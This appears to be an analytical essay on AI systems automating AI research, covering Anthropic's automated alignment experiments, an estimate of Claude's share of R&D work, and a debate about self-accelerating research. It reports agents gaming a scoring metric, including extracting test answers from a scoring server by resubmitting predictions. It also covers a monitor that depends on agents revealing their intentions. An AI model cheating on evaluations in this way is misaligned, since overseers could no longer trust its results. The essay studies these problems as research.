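The metric is the "performance gap recovered":

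PGR = (taught student − weak teacher) / (fully trained student − weak teacher).

The fully trained student is the strong model after it has learned from correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully trained student 90%. A student that reaches 67% with only the teacher's help has recovered 7 of the 30 percentage points between them, a PGR of 0.23. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods on a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and their best result was also a PGR of 0.23.

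Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example, that would bring the student to 89%. The work cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because two people working eight hours a day for a week would have spent only 112 hours. They were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

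The agents also looked for ways round the problem, and the researchers hadn't predicted any of the ones they found:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer.
- In programming, where the student had to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result.
- Some agents trained a model many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next.
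- Some extracted the correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would change one prediction and resubmit, and if the score rose, the new prediction was right.

Wen and colleagues removed the cheating entries they detected. Limiting submissions didn't help much unless the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. With unlimited submissions, the agents could repeatedly use the test set to choose between versions, which makes it hard to trust the 0.97 as reported.

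The better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter about twice the best human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly, but also say that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

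Anthropic had better results in August 2026, when it had Claude work on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. This time Anthropic measured most of the behaviours with three to five benchmarks each, kept other benchmarks hidden, and rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities. Depending on the behaviour, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

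In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples.

Cheating was less of a problem, or at least less visible. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. But the monitor was another copy of Claude, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic also checked for damage to only a limited set of abilities, so a method that made the model worse at writing poetry, for example, could have passed.

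The difference between the two studies suggests that several varied tests, some of them hidden, can prevent much of the narrow optimisation seen in the first. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the studies also differed in their problems and models.

### Anthropic's 26% estimate

These experiments used problems that people had prepared for agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's ordinary research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

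Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which is what Anthropic means by "leading", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, and Claude reads the logs, writes a fix and tests it, the work is at level 4. The work would be at level 3 if she had to tell Claude where to look and correct each step.

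Anthropic produced the figure by having its own models rate internal records of work, including Slack messages. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits that there is no standard method for such estimates and that AI is judging work that AI produced.

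The estimate is also weak evidence of how much faster research is going. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part took people no time, the other 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, if Claude's share is mainly easy tasks that were never delaying anyone.

Outsiders have not been able to settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain, because much of it fitted several interpretations.

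### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI research is easy enough to check that it could speed itself up. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he expects AI to take over AI research completely around 2030 or 2031, and then to make four or five years of progress in one year.

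Greenblatt's argument starts with tasks like the one Karpathy's agent performed. A company can have a model train thousands of small models and reward it for good results. It can also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it. He thinks such practice may be easier to learn from than mathematics. Someone trying to halve a model's training time can see when she is halfway there, whereas it is often hard to tell how close one is to proving a theorem. Improvements to training also tend to add up, as Karpathy's 20 changes did.

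Patel objects that the most important research may involve new ways of thinking about a problem. A model rewarded for improving small training runs might never come up with scaling laws, for example. Greenblatt replies that scaling laws are easy to explain, and that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does. He thinks a more serious difficulty is deciding how to run very large experiments, because even a rich company gets only a few attempts. Developers can get more attempts by working with smaller models, though the final result is somewhat worse.

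The experiments so far support him on small models. Agents cheaply raised scores on clear metrics, sometimes beyond what people had managed, and some of the gains carried over to larger models. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the large experiments that he considers hardest. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can look excellent on small models and do almost nothing in a company's real training system. Claude did better with Opus 4.8, but it experimented on the large model itself and could try more than 50 solutions. Also, that work reduced bad behaviour rather than trying to make a model more capable.

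Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about how much AI progress depends on human experts. Patel points to the billions of dollars that laboratories spend on expert-made data, and doubts that anyone could have made GPT-3.5 good at programming without it. Greenblatt estimates that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing. Patel answers that oil accounts for only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

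A small share of spending can be essential, as Patel says, but that doesn't show that expert data is essential. Greenblatt's better argument is that training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and now use AI to help build them. If so, the important human contribution is close to what Wang describes as choosing the evaluation. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are trying to measure part of this by combining methods from 2019 onwards with the best 2026 data, and data from 2019 onwards with the best current methods. This won't isolate the experts' contribution, because much of the improvement in pretraining data came from better filtering of the web.

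### Learning on the job

Even if AI gets much better at AI research, it would still need to learn law, sales and politics, where it has had little practice. It could do this by becoming more sample-efficient, so that it learns more from each example, or by acquiring continual learning, so that it learns each job while doing it.

Greenblatt combines the two. He would train a model in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on, has limited resources and can make its position worse through mistakes. It might then learn to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC by working there, without having studied TSMC first. As evidence, he estimates that a leading model can understand a large, unfamiliar program in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks. After that it stops improving and never catches up with someone who has worked on the program for two years.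 He thinks models from around early 2025 could match only about a day of human study.

Reed has three replies. First, he doubts that developers have a good record of improving sample efficiency, and cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most gains in ability for a given amount of computing to better data. Second, the data for most tasks doesn't exist, and learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Third, a laboratory needs a varied set of real problems to compare continual-learning methods. Human learning evolved in response to such problems, but a closed datacentre wouldn't have them.

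The second reply works against a model that is never deployed, but less well against one that is. Suppose one AI sales agent needs 20,000 client meetings to become competent and another needs only 20. Neither knows anything about these clients before the first meeting, but the second agent could be competent within a month, while the first would need an enormous company to practise in. Sample efficiency could therefore make deployment far less "laborious, painful and expensive" than Reed expects, though deployment would still be necessary.

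His third reply is harder to answer. A laboratory could build 1,000 artificial worlds, train models in 900 of them and compare learning methods on the other 100. But all 1,000 might share something that real jobs lack, such as quick and honest feedback. A method that learned fast from such feedback would score best in the laboratory, then fail with a client who is too polite to complain. The designers could add polite clients to their worlds, but only if they knew that such clients mattered.

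The alignment experiments partly support Reed. If Wen and colleagues had tested their second-best method only on mathematics, they would have thought it worked generally. They needed a different kind of problem to discover that it didn't, but they found one in an ordinary laboratory programming dataset and didn't need problems from customers. We don't yet know whether varied laboratory problems are also enough for continual learning. A good test would rank several learning methods in artificial worlds, then have each learn a few dozen real jobs to see whether the ranking held. That would require some deployment, but far less than deployment across the whole economy.

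Greenblatt argues that even if models fail to learn jobs like politics, AI could transform the world just by being very good at designing chips, robots and factories. In his analogy, someone with steamships and machine guns could have transformed the eighteenth century without understanding Parliament. This may be true, but it is a weaker claim than that AI would quickly become good at everything. Robots and factories also have to work in the physical world, where Levine and others doubt that simulated practice is enough.

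### Whether good evaluations become scarcer

Several people who build automated researchers think choosing the evaluation will matter more as experiments become easier to run. Wen and colleagues write that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to "designing evals". Jiang compares the engineer's new job to designing a hill for an agent to climb.

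The arithmetic of choosing the best model by its test score supports them. Raising the correlation between score and usefulness from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the chosen model about 0.5 standard deviations more useful when a laboratory has 100 candidates, and 0.77 when it has 10,000. Having a hundred times as many candidates therefore increases the gain from the better test by about half. This calculation assumes that candidates don't exploit the test's errors. Wen's agents did, and a reliable test matters even more when that happens.

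But evaluation can become more valuable without becoming scarcer if the supply grows too. Greenblatt says that models are already good at building training environments once somebody has decided what to put in them. OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to look for invalid results. Before anyone relies on a new test, an agent could also try overnight to cheat on it, which would be an easy way to find some of the faults that surprised Wen and colleagues.

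Deciding what a test should reward is harder to hand over to AI systems, and the people who do it have limited time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff outside technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers had started to put more emphasis on judgment and independence, and less on technical expertise. These findings come from one unusual company, and judgment covers much more than choosing evaluations, but they fit the view that people's attention is becoming scarce relative to the work agents can do.

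Evaluation is not necessarily becoming scarce relative to computing power, because using cheap agents produces more ideas to test, which takes more chips. Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes in two days because each one took a few minutes on a small model. With a full-size model, a laboratory may have enough computing power for only a handful of attempts, however good its tests are.
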